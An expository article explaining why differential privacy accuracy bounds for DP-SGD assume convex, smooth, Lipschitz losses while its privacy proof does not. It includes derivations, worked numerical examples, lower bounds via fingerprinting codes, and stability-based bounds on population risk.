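# Why differential privacy analyses assume convexity and smoothness, and what extending them to nonconvex neural networks requires

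## What does DP-SGD guarantee, and for which losses?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output of a computation. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau later used it to release redistricting data from the 2020 census. It is used in machine learning because trained models can retain details of their training records, and someone with access to a model can sometimes recover them.

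Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the dominant method of private training, according to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026). It modifies ordinary training by capping the size of each record's contribution to every update and adding random noise. Google's VaultGemma is a recent example of a large language model trained with differential privacy.

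Theorems about DP-SGD limit either what the trained model can reveal or how much worse it performs than the best model available. Most theorems of the second kind assume that the loss (the function that measures the model's errors) is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss is not convex. How much this matters depends on which theorems use the assumption and where they use it.

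### Differential privacy

The definition of differential privacy compares two *neighbouring* data sets, which differ in one record. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which gave DP-SGD its present form, one data set contains the record and the other lacks it. Some papers instead keep the size fixed and swap one record for another. A swap is a removal followed by an addition, so the choice mostly changes constants.

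A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring data sets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, adding or removing your record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. With ε = 1, the probability can change by a factor of up to 2.7, and with ε = 8, by a factor of almost 3,000. δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise did nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so δ should be well below one over the number of records. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, suggests typical values of around 1 for ε and at most one in a million for δ.

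The inequality holds whatever else an attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows the full training procedure, and controls all the other records.

### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

The simplest way to meet the definition is to compute the true answer and add noise. How much noise depends on the *sensitivity* of the computation f, the furthest its output can move between neighbours:

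Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖.

Counting the diabetics in a hospital database has sensitivity 1, but summing their incomes has no finite sensitivity unless we first cap each person's contribution.

The *Gaussian mechanism* adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to each coordinate of the answer. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, restate the classical rule: for ε below 1, it is enough to take s = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For the count of diabetics with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that gives s ≈ 9.7, which is harmless to a count of 5,000 and ruinous to a count of 12. Balle and Wang also derived the exact condition, valid for every ε:

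Φ(Δ/2s − εs/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2s − εs/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In their experiments, calibrating to this condition removed at least a third of the noise variance. Both formulas contain Δ and s and nothing else about f.

### One step of DP-SGD

Training searches for a parameter vector θ, a list of d numbers, at which the loss is low. Write ℓ(θ; x) for the loss on one record x. Its gradient with respect to θ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a random batch of records, averages their gradients and moves θ a little the other way. Abadi and colleagues changed the step as follows:

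1. Put each record in the batch independently with probability q.
2. For each record xᵢ in the batch, compute its own gradient gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ).
3. Clip it: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient longer than the threshold C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in each coordinate, divide by a fixed number b, and move: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/b)(Σ ḡᵢ + noise).

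Here η is the step size and σ is the *noise multiplier*. Take a model with two parameters, a batch of three records, C = 1, σ = 1, b = 3 and η = 0.1.

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 3 | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.7, 1.8). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.9), the noisy sum is (1.2, 2.7). Dividing by 3 gives (0.4, 0.9), and the parameters move from (1, 1) to (0.96, 0.91). Plain gradient descent would have moved them to about (0.84, 0.81).

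Removing record 1 subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from the clipped sum, leaving (1.1, 1.0). This shift has length 1. Without clipping, it would have had length 5, and noise of standard deviation 1 would have done little to mask it. All three gradients point up and to the right, so the clipped sum has nearly the same direction as the unclipped one. When gradients point in conflicting directions, clipping can change the sum's direction considerably, which is a problem for accuracy but doesn't affect privacy.

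### Why the guarantee holds for any loss

Suppose first that every record takes part in every step (q = 1). Adding or removing a record changes the clipped sum by at most C, so its sensitivity is C. The noise has standard deviation σC, so each step is one use of the Gaussian mechanism.

To add up many steps, Steinke works with the *privacy loss*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed output under D and its probability under D′. For Gaussian noise this quantity is itself normally distributed, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, where ρ is at most Δ²/2s². With Δ = C and s = σC the threshold cancels, and the bound for one step is ρ = 1/(2σ²). Across steps the bounds add. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, built a version of differential privacy around this bookkeeping, in which ρ is the privacy parameter. T steps cost T/(2σ²) in total, and the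 total converts back by the formula

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

A hundred steps with σ = 20 give ρ = 0.125, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ that is ε ≈ 2.5.

The steps of DP-SGD are not independent, because the gradients at step 50 depend on the parameters at step 50, which depend on all the earlier updates and so on the data. Steinke's proof for this adaptive case shows that the steps' privacy bounds still add, provided that step 50 meets its own bound for *every* value the earlier outputs might have taken. Clipping ensures this because it caps the gradient at every θ.

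The sum bounds the privacy loss against an observer who sees every intermediate model. Discarding part of an output cannot increase the privacy loss, so the same ε holds against an observer who sees only the final model.

This argument uses the loss only as a rule that takes a record and a parameter vector θ and returns another vector. That vector could come from a convex loss, a neural network with a billion parameters, or a table of random numbers. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) explains that clipping enforces the sensitivity regardless of the loss function. The only structural requirement is that each record's gradient depends on that record and θ alone. Batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales each record's signals using the rest of the batch, violates this requirement.

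*Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) points out that many earlier methods used convexity or smoothness in the privacy analysis itself, which ruled them out for deep learning. Abadi and colleagues clip a network's gradients because nobody knows in advance how large they will be.

Random batches make the guarantee much stronger, since a record that sits out a step loses nothing in it. Abadi and colleagues proved that, for constants c₁ and c₂ and any ε below c₁q²T, a noise multiplier of

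σ ≥ c₂ · q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε

is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy over T steps. They also wrote a numerical procedure, the moments accountant, that computes ε for particular settings. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps it gives ε ≈ 1.26, where the best general-purpose composition theorem of the time gave 9.34. If every record took part in every step, the formula for full batches would put ε above 400. Again the proof uses the clipping bound, the noise and the sampling, and no property of the loss.

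Most implementations shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, but report an ε computed as if each record entered each batch independently. That ε can be wrong, because shuffling has weaker provable guarantees. Ertan and van Dijk proved that for one shuffled pass over the data in M updates, either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or a worst-case attacker gains a sizeable advantage. For M = 10,000, the threshold is about 0.23. Below it, the attacker's distance from blind guessing is at least 0.32, where 0.71 would mean certainty. The same limit holds for independent sampling up to a constant factor.

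The divisor b can also weaken the guarantee. If b is a fixed public number, dividing by it reveals nothing. But many implementations divide by the actual batch size, or by the expected size q times n, where n is the number of records. Adding a record changes the actual size whenever the record lands in the batch, and always changes the expected size, so the scale of the published noise depends on whether the record is present. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the true guarantee can then be weaker than the reported one, and that the gap grows with the number of parameters. They audited four published methods on small data sets and measured leakage above the reported level in all four. The same flaw would exist with a convex loss.

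### What accuracy means, and four conditions on the loss

A useless model can easily satisfy a privacy guarantee, so we also need to measure how well the model performs. The two standard measures are the *empirical risk* of θ, which is its average loss on the n training records, and its *population risk*, which is its expected loss on a new record from the distribution that produced the data. The *excess* empirical or population risk is the difference between that risk and the lowest value any permitted θ attains. For a hospital's model, empirical risk covers the patients already in the training records, and population risk covers future patients.

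Bounds on these quantities depend on some combination of four conditions. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014), the standard reference for the convex case, uses all four.

- A loss is *L-Lipschitz* if its gradient never has length above L. Moving θ by a distance r then changes the loss by at most Lr.
- It is *convex* if it lies above each of its tangents: ℓ(θ′) ≥ ℓ(θ) + ⟨∇ℓ(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ for all θ and θ′. Every local minimum is then a global one.
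- It is *μ-strongly convex* if it clears each tangent by at least (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖². The bowl curves upwards in every direction, and it has a single lowest point.
- It is *β-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A smooth loss has no kinks.

The table applies the conditions to four losses. In the first three, each record is a vector x of length at most 1 with a label y, which is +1 or −1 for the logistic and hinge losses and a number for the squared loss. The fourth is the loss of a very small neural network with two weights, u and v, and one ReLU unit (a component that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero). The network's task is to output 1 for the input 1.

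| Loss | Lipschitz | Convex | Strongly convex | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: ln(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)) | Yes, L = 1 | Yes | No | Yes, β = 1/4 |
| Hinge: max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩) | Yes, L = 1 | Yes | No | No, kink at y⟨θ, x⟩ = 1 |
| Squared: ½(⟨θ, x⟩ − y)² | Only on a bounded set | Yes | Only on average, if the records span every direction | Yes, β = 1 |
| ReLU network: ½(v · max(0, u) − 1)² | Only on a bounded set | No | No | No, kink at u = 0 |

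The network's loss is not convex. The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give the correct output and a loss of zero, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the output is 1.56 and the loss is 0.16. A convex function cannot rise between two of its lowest points. The gradient is also unbounded. For example, at (10, 10) each of its coordinates is 990.

No loss can be both Lipschitz and strongly convex over all of space, because a strongly convex function grows at least quadratically and its gradients become ever steeper. Theorists therefore restrict θ to a bounded convex set and, after each step, move any θ that has left the set back to its nearest point in the set. Bassily and colleagues note that on a set of diameter R, the strong convexity constant μ can be at most 2L/R, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

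### Where the assumptions enter

Bassily and colleagues proved privacy and accuracy separately for a close relative of DP-SGD. Their algorithm assumes an L-Lipschitz loss instead of clipping gradients, and scales the noise to L rather than to the clipping threshold C. The privacy proof relies on Gaussian noise, sampling and composition, but not on convexity. The accuracy proof applies a known result on how fast stochastic gradient descent approaches the minimum of a convex function to the same noisy updates. Without convexity, the privacy guarantee is unchanged, but the main step of the accuracy proof fails.

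DP-SGD's privacy guarantee would still hold if every gradient were replaced with random numbers, but the model would learn nothing. Whether noisy steps produce an accurate model depends on the shape of the loss function, so any claim about accuracy is a claim about optimisation. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues trained networks at ε = 8 that came within about 1.3 percentage points of the non-private baseline's accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and about 7 points on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The same privacy theorem applied in both cases, and neither gap could be predicted from it. In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, the noise required by their limit still lowers accuracy substantially.

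Theorists can drop convexity if they accept weaker guarantees, but they can rarely drop every assumption. Mukherjee and Liu (2025) proved in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods* that DP-SGD converges with probability one on both nonconvex and strongly convex losses, provided the loss is smooth and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The ReLU network in the table does not meet the smoothness condition.

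The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that every intermediate model is published, and it does not require the loss to be convex or smooth. Some proofs obtain tighter privacy bounds by assuming that only the final model is released, but they restrict the loss, typically to convex and smooth functions.

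## How does the standard accuracy bound use convexity?

The standard accuracy proof for noisy gradient descent tracks the squared distance between the current parameters and the best ones. If the loss is convex, a gradient step tends to shrink that distance whenever the loss is above its minimum. The distance cannot fall below zero, so the loss cannot stay high for many steps.

### The algorithm and its noise

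The proof is simplest when every step uses all n records. Let F(θ) be the empirical risk (the average loss on the n records), W a convex set of permitted parameters with diameter D, and θ* a point of W where F is lowest. Each record's loss is L-Lipschitz, so there is no need to clip. The update is

θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − η(∇F(θₜ) + zₜ)),

where zₜ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each of the d coordinates, and Π moves any point outside W to the nearest point of W.

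The privacy target determines s. Papers on this subject usually define neighbours by a swap, which changes ∇F by at most 2L/n. By the accounting rule for Gaussian noise (sensitivity squared over 2s²), each step costs at most 2L²/(n²s²), and T steps cost T times as much. The total converts to a privacy parameter of about ε if

s² = 8L²T ln(1/δ)/(nε)².

For a target of ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵, the conversion formula gives 1.02, so the constant should be slightly larger than 8. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for a version with random batches. *Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization* (2022) has 64 in place of 8 because it uses a looser composition theorem. The variance grows as L²T log(1/δ)/(nε)² in both papers.

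### The derivation

Write gₜ = ∇F(θₜ) + zₜ for the noisy gradient. Expanding the square gives

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, θₜ − θ*⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

This is an inequality because the projection Π onto the convex set W never moves a point further from any member of W. This step uses the convexity of W, but not yet the convexity of the loss.

When we average over the noise, zₜ disappears from the inner product because it has mean zero and is independent of θₜ. The expected squared length of zₜ is ds², and the Lipschitz condition caps the length of ∇F at L. The expected value of ‖gₜ‖² is therefore at most L² + ds², which we call G².

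The next line is where the proof uses the convexity of the loss:

⟨∇F(θₜ), θₜ − θ*⟩ ≥ F(θₜ) − F(θ*).

It is the tangent condition from the definition of convexity, applied at θₜ and θ* and rearranged. For example, if F(θ) = θ²/2 with its minimum at 0, then at θ = 3 the left side is 9 and the right side is 4.5. The higher the loss, the more strongly the downhill direction must point towards θ*. Substituting this into the expanded square gives

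2η · E[F(θₜ) − F(θ*)] ≤ E‖θₜ − θ*‖² − E‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² + η²G².

Add up these inequalities over T steps. Each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. The last is subtracted and can be dropped, and the first is at most D² because W is bounded. Dividing by 2ηT,

(1/T) Σ E[F(θₜ) − F(θ*)] ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

This limits the average loss along the path, but the algorithm has to output a single model. It outputs the average of the parameter vectors, θ̄. Convexity comes in a second time here, because the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. With the best step size, η = D/(G√T), the result is

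E[F(θ̄)] − F(θ*) ≤ DG/√T = D√((L² + ds²)/T).

Finally, insert the value of s². The T in the noise variance cancels the T in the denominator, which leaves

E[F(θ̄)] − F(θ*) ≤ LD√(1/T + 8r²), where r = √(d ln(1/δ))/(nε).

Doubling the number of steps doubles the noise variance at each step, but averaging over twice as many steps halves its effect, so only the 1/T term depends on the length of training. After 1/r² steps the bound is 3LDr, and further training cannot bring it below about 2.8LDr. The excess empirical risk is therefore of order LDr.

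At T = 1/r², the noise vector has a typical length of √(ds²) = √8·L, nearly three times the length of the largest possible gradient, so a single step is mostly noise. The method still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, while the gradients of a convex loss keep pulling towards the same θ*.

### What fails without each assumption

The convex inequality fails for the two-weight network from the previous section, whose loss is ½(v · max(0, u) − 1)². At u = −1 and v = 1, the ReLU unit outputs zero, so the loss is ½. Small changes to either weight leave the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero. The inequality would then require 0 ≥ ½, whichever minimum we choose as θ*. Because the gradient gives no information about where the minimum is, gradient descent steps at this point consist entirely of noise. The averaging step can also fail, because the midpoint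 between two zero-loss solutions of this network does not have zero loss.

The Lipschitz constant L enters the bound twice, as a cap on the true gradient and as the scale of the noise. It has to cover every possible record, including records that are not in the data set. *Private Stochastic Optimization with Large Worst-Case Lipschitz Parameter* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives an example from linear regression with one-dimensional data, where the inputs and labels follow normal distributions with variance at most 1, cut off at ±10¹⁰. L is then at least 10²⁰, although the root-mean-square size of the gradients is at most 5. The bound LD·r still holds, but it is too large to be useful.

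The proof uses D, the diameter of the domain W, only to bound the distance from the starting point to θ*. If W is a ball and training starts at its centre, the radius can replace D. The same proof works on an unbounded domain if we know in advance roughly how far θ* is from the starting point.

The derivation does not use smoothness. At a kink, a convex function has many lines that touch it from below, and the slope of any of them (a *subgradient*) satisfies the convex inequality. The proof therefore covers the hinge loss of support vector machines, as Bassily and colleagues noted in 2014 for their own version. Individual steps may also raise the loss, as long as the average loss over all steps is low.

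This improved on the best earlier bounds for losses with kinks by a factor of √n. *Objective perturbation*, which adds a random linear term to the loss and then minimises the result, already had the right rate for smooth losses, but its privacy proof needs smoothness. Bassily and colleagues showed that rounding off the kinks first does not achieve that rate, even with a single parameter. For any amount of rounding of a hinge-type loss, there is a data set on which objective perturbation has an excess risk of order at least 1/√n per record. Noisy gradient descent achieves order 1/n on the same data set, up to logarithmic factors.

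### Strongly convex losses

If the loss is μ-strongly convex, the key inequality has an extra term:

⟨∇F(θₜ), θₜ − θ*⟩ ≥ F(θₜ) − F(θ*) + (μ/2)‖θₜ − θ*‖².

The pull towards θ* now grows with the distance from it. Let the step size shrink over time as ηₜ = 1/(μt), and write aₜ for the expected squared distance at step t. The same algebra gives

E[F(θₜ) − F(θ*)] ≤ (μ/2)((t − 1)aₜ − t·aₜ₊₁) + G²/(2μt).

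The distances again cancel when we add up the steps. This time even the starting distance disappears, because its coefficient at t = 1 is zero. The average excess risk is at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2μT). Inserting the noise variance turns this into

(1 + ln T) · (L²/2μ) · (1/T + 8r²).

For large T, the bound is of order L²r²/μ, ignoring the logarithm. When r is 0.01, r² is 0.0001, so strong convexity can help a great deal. It helps less when μ is small, which happens in many regression problems because some combinations of features hardly vary. *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2023) states a bound of the same form without the logarithm, for a closely related definition of privacy.

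Smoothness is again unnecessary here, although some other methods for strongly convex losses rely on it. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) assumes a smooth loss throughout its analysis of an algorithm that draws one Gaussian vector z at the start, adds ⟨z, θ⟩ to the loss, and then runs ordinary gradient descent. At the minimum of the perturbed loss, the gradient of the original loss is −z. Strong convexity then limits the excess risk at that point to ‖z‖²/(2μ), which averages dσ²/(2μ) if each coordinate of z has variance σ². The bound for noisy gradient descent also contains the dimension times the noise variance, divided by μ.

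### The optimal rates

Bassily and colleagues proved their 2014 bounds for an algorithm that picks one random record per step, takes n² steps and outputs the last parameter vector. Their upper bounds have extra logarithmic factors, partly because the last vector is harder to analyse than the average of the vectors.

They also define risk as the sum of the losses over all records, whereas this section uses the average, so their figures must be divided by n to compare them with the derivation above. The table gives both versions for L = D = 1, without constants or logarithmic factors. Its last two rows are for *pure* differential privacy, where δ = 0.

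| Loss and privacy | Upper bound, total | Upper bound, per record | Lower bound, per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, (ε, δ) | √d/ε | √d/(nε) | √d/(nε) |
| μ-strongly convex, (ε, δ) | d/(μnε²) | d/(μn²ε²) | d/(n²ε²) |
| Convex, pure ε | d/ε | d/(nε) | d/(nε) |
| μ-strongly convex, pure ε | d²/(μnε²) | d²/(μn²ε²) | d²/(n²ε²) |

Every point of W has an excess risk of at most LD per record. LD is 1 in the table, so each lower bound there applies only while it is below 1. For other values of L and D, the convex rows scale with LD. The upper and lower bounds for strongly convex losses match only when μ is close to its largest possible value, which is on the order of L/D, up to a constant factor.

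Under pure privacy, the bound scales with the number of parameters as d instead of √d. For convex losses, the optimal pure-privacy method draws θ at random from W, with a probability that falls exponentially as its loss rises. Gradient descent is not known to reach the pure-privacy rate, because the composition rule that lets it take so many steps requires δ above zero.

### Why no private algorithm can do better

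A lower bound must hold for every possible private algorithm. Bassily and colleagues reduced the question to the simpler task of publishing the average of n vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/√d.

Under pure privacy, a counting argument is enough. One can choose 2^(d/2) such vectors that are all at least 1/8 apart and, for each one, form a data set of n copies of it. Suppose a private algorithm's output is within 1/16 of the data set's average at least half the time, on every one of these data sets. Any two of the data sets differ in n records, so moving from one to another changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(εn). On the first data set, the output must therefore be within 1/16 of each of the 2^(d/2) vectors with probability at least ½e^(−εn). The regions around the vectors do not overlap, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and n must be at least roughly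 d/(3ε).

When there are more records than that, one pads the hard data set with equal numbers of a fixed vector and its negative. The padding cancels in the sum but dilutes the average, so the unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to d/(nε). The theory for pure privacy now also covers losses that are not Lipschitz. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) establishes the rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when only the k-th moment of the gradients is bounded. The privacy term becomes (d/(nε))^(1−1/k), which approaches the rate in the table as k grows.

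The counting argument fails when δ is above zero, because the tiny probabilities it relies on can all be smaller than δ. In *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) replaced it with an argument based on *fingerprinting codes*, a tool for catching software and film pirates. A fingerprinting code assigns each of n users a string of d bits, which is hidden in their copy. If several users combine their copies into a pirated one, a tracing procedure can identify at least one of them, and it rarely accuses an innocent user. The procedure assumes only that wherever all the pirates have the same bit, the pirated copy has that bit too.

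Treat the users' strings as the records of a data set, and suppose that a private algorithm publishes the average of each column fairly accurately. In a column where every record has a 1, the published average is close to 1. Rounding the averages therefore produces a valid pirated copy, from which the tracing procedure can identify someone in the data. If we replace that person's record, privacy ensures that the output hardly changes, so the procedure would still identify them after their record is gone. A good code rules this out. Such codes exist with d of about n² bits, so accurate private averages are impossible when n is below about √d. The same padding argument, with the dependence on ε included, gives an unavoidable error of order √d/(nε).

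Two very simple losses turn this into a bound on excess risk:

- For the linear loss −⟨θ, x⟩ on the unit ball, the minimiser θ* is the unit vector in the direction of the average record. On the hard data sets, the average has a known length m of order √d/(nε). The excess risk of θ is at least (m/2)‖θ − θ*‖². If a private θ came close to θ*, multiplying it by m would give an accurate private average, which is impossible. The excess risk is therefore of order m.
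- For the quadratic loss ½‖θ − x‖², which is strongly convex, the minimiser is the average itself. The excess risk of θ is exactly half its squared distance from the average, so the rate is the square of the error, d/(n²ε²).

Both losses are smooth, so assuming smoothness cannot improve the worst-case rate for empirical risk. They also belong to any wider class that includes nonconvex losses, so dropping convexity can make the worst case harder but not easier.

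The 2014 lower bound lacked the factor √log(1/δ). *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) added it for averages. The proof runs the private algorithm on data in which every record appears k times, with k of order log(1/δ) when ε = 1. The algorithm still gives each group of copies some privacy, so the fingerprinting attack applies to a data set with only n/k distinct records. The resulting bound holds for δ from somewhat below 1/n down to exponentially small values, and it matches the r in the derivation up to a constant.

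Liu and Lu (2021), in *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM*, extended the lower bound to problems with no restriction on θ. They take a hard loss on a bounded set and extend it outside the set as a convex function that rises with distance. Leaving the set then never lowers the loss, so the dependence on d does not come from the bounded domain. Particular kinds of loss are exceptions, such as those of linear models whose records span few directions. The general rate still holds, and *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes noisy gradient descent on the full data set as optimal for empirical risk.

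### A worked example

Suppose there are n = 50,000 records, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose also that the loss is logistic, each record has length at most 1, and θ ranges over the unit ball. Then L = 1, and the centre of the ball is at most 1 from θ*, so starting there gives a bound of 3r after 1/r² steps.

| Parameters d | r | Bound on excess risk, 3r |
|---|---|---|
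| 1,000 | 0.0021 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.068 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.1 | 6.4 |

For comparison, θ = 0 uses no data and assigns each label a probability of 50% for every record. Its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and no θ in the unit ball has a loss below 0.31, so its excess risk is at most 0.38. With a thousand parameters, the theorem guarantees a model very close to the best one. With a million, the guarantee is only about twice as good as the one for θ = 0, and with a billion it is vacuous.

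Strengthening privacy by lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises r by only about 40%, whereas halving ε doubles it. Reducing r to 0.0021 for the billion-parameter model at the same ε and δ would require 50 million records.

A better proof could improve the constant 3, but it could not give a useful bound for all convex problems at the size in the last row. At that size, the lower bound implies that every private algorithm has an excess risk of at least a fixed fraction of LD on some convex problem. This applies to the hardest data sets, and the data sets people train on can be much easier.

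## What does smoothness add to the convex bounds?

Smoothness cannot improve the worst-case bound on excess empirical risk, but it extends the guarantee from the training records to new ones and reduces the number of gradients needed to reach it. Both benefits arise because, when the loss is convex and smooth, taking a small enough gradient step from each of two parameter vectors never moves them further apart.

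### How a step changes the distance between two models

Take two parameter vectors u and v and apply the step θ → θ − η∇f(θ) to both. Write h for the difference between their gradients, ∇f(u) − ∇f(v). The new squared distance is

‖u − v‖² − 2η⟨h, u − v⟩ + η²‖h‖².

The last term pushes the vectors apart. If f is convex and β-smooth, the middle term can outweigh it, because

⟨h, u − v⟩ ≥ ‖h‖²/β.

The proof uses the function φ(θ) = f(θ) − ⟨∇f(v), θ⟩, which is also convex and β-smooth. Its gradient is zero at v, so v minimizes φ, and its gradient at u is h. Because φ is β-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/β from u lowers φ by at least ‖h‖²/(2β), so φ(u) − φ(v) ≥ ‖h‖²/(2β). Repeating the argument with u and v swapped gives a second inequality of the same form, and adding the two proves the claim.

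The new squared distance is therefore at most ‖u − v‖² − η(2/β − η)‖h‖². For any η up to 2/β, this is no more than the old squared distance, so the step is *nonexpansive*. For the logistic loss on records of length at most 1, β is 1/4, so the step is nonexpansive for step sizes up to 8. Projecting both vectors onto a convex set is also nonexpansive, and adding the same noise to both leaves their distance unchanged. The lemma therefore applies to the noisy, projected steps of private training.

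Without convexity, the middle term can have the wrong sign. The triangle inequality then gives a new distance of at most (1 + ηβ)‖u − v‖. The hill-shaped loss −βθ²/2 reaches this bound, since each step multiplies θ by exactly 1 + ηβ. The factor compounds with each step, so with ηβ = 0.1, a hundred steps can stretch a gap nearly 14,000-fold.

Without smoothness, the gradients at u and v can differ by 2L however close the two vectors are, so one step can increase the distance between them by up to 2ηL. With the loss |θ| and η = 0.1, the points 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.099 and 0.099. Convexity still keeps ⟨h, u − v⟩ nonnegative, where h is the difference between the gradients at u and v, so the squared distance grows by at most 4η²L² per step.

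The table shows how far apart two vectors can be if they start at a distance g.

| Loss | After one step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Convex and β-smooth, η ≤ 2/β | g | g |
| β-smooth, not convex | (1 + ηβ)g | 13,781g if ηβ = 0.1 |
| Convex and L-Lipschitz, with kinks | √(g² + 4η²L²) | √(g² + 400η²L²) |
| L-Lipschitz only | g + 2ηL | g + 200ηL |

### Uniform stability

An algorithm is *γ-uniformly stable* if swapping one training record changes the resulting model's expected loss on any record by at most γ. Such an algorithm generalises, in that its population risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most γ on average. This is because training records and new records come from the same distribution, so the expected loss on a new record equals the expected loss on a training record if we had replaced it before training. By stability, that replacement changes the expected loss by at most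 γ.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used nonexpansive steps to prove that stochastic gradient descent is stable. The proof compares two runs on neighbouring data sets of n records, with the same random choices and one record per step. Each step has probability 1/n of using the record that differs, which widens the gap between the two models by at most 2ηL. Otherwise the step uses a shared record and the gap does not grow. After T steps the expected gap is at most 2ηLT/n, so the expected change in loss on any record is at most 2ηL²T/n. Averaging the parameter vectors along the path halves this bound, and the number of parameters does not appear in either bound.

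For smooth nonconvex losses, Hardt and colleagues proved a weaker result, using step sizes that shrink as c/t. Over T steps, the stretching factors 1 + βc/t multiply to about T^(βc), which is polynomial in T. With βc = 0.1, a hundred steps stretch a gap about 1.7-fold. The two runs are also identical until they first draw the record that differs, which usually takes many steps. The resulting stability bound is of order T^(βc/(1+βc))/n. They could not prove a reasonable bound for full-batch gradient descent, which uses the differing record from the first step. In their experiments with image and language networks, the distance between models trained on neighbouring data sets grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth.

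### The optimal rate on new records

There are two simpler ways to bound population risk, but neither gives the best rate for private training:

- One can bound the gap between empirical and population risk for all θ at once. For some convex losses this gap is of order √(d/n), which is useless when there are as many parameters as records.
- One can use each record only once. Every gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, and the proof in the previous section applies to population risk directly. But the noise in a single step must then mask a whole record's gradient, and the usual accounting gives a privacy error of order √n · LDr, which is √n times too large.

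Stability allows the algorithm to reuse records. Before we choose the step size, the bound on excess empirical risk from the previous section is D²/(2ηT) + η(L² + ds²)/2, with ds² = 8L²Tr². For full-batch steps, a swap changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n, so stability adds ηL²T/n. The lowest empirical risk is on average no higher than the lowest population risk, so we can measure the excess against the latter. With the best step size, the sum is

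LD√(1/T + 8r² + 2/n).

After n steps, this is of order LD(1/√n + r). In the earlier logistic example with 50,000 records, the bound is 0.0098 with a thousand parameters, compared with 0.0075 for empirical risk. With a million parameters, both bounds are 0.19 because the privacy noise is much larger than the sampling error.

Bassily and colleagues established this rate in 2019 for a version with random batches. Their best earlier bound was of order n^(−1/4) when d is about n and ε is about 1, which for 50,000 records means 0.067 instead of 0.0045, ignoring constants. Their theorem requires

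β ≤ (L/M) · min(√(n/2), 1/(2√2 · r)),

where M is the radius of the permitted set W. The condition keeps the chosen step size below 2/β. It is mild: with a million parameters in the example, β may be as high as 5.2, and the logistic loss has β = 1/4. The hinge loss fails it for any n, because its gradient jumps.

No private algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The 1/√n term is necessary even without privacy. To bound the other term from below, Bassily and colleagues converted any private algorithm for population risk into one for empirical risk. The converted algorithm treats the data set as the distribution, draws n records from it with replacement, and runs the original algorithm on them. With high probability no record appears more than about log(1/δ) times, so privacy weakens by only about that factor, and the lower bound for empirical risk also applies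 to population risk.

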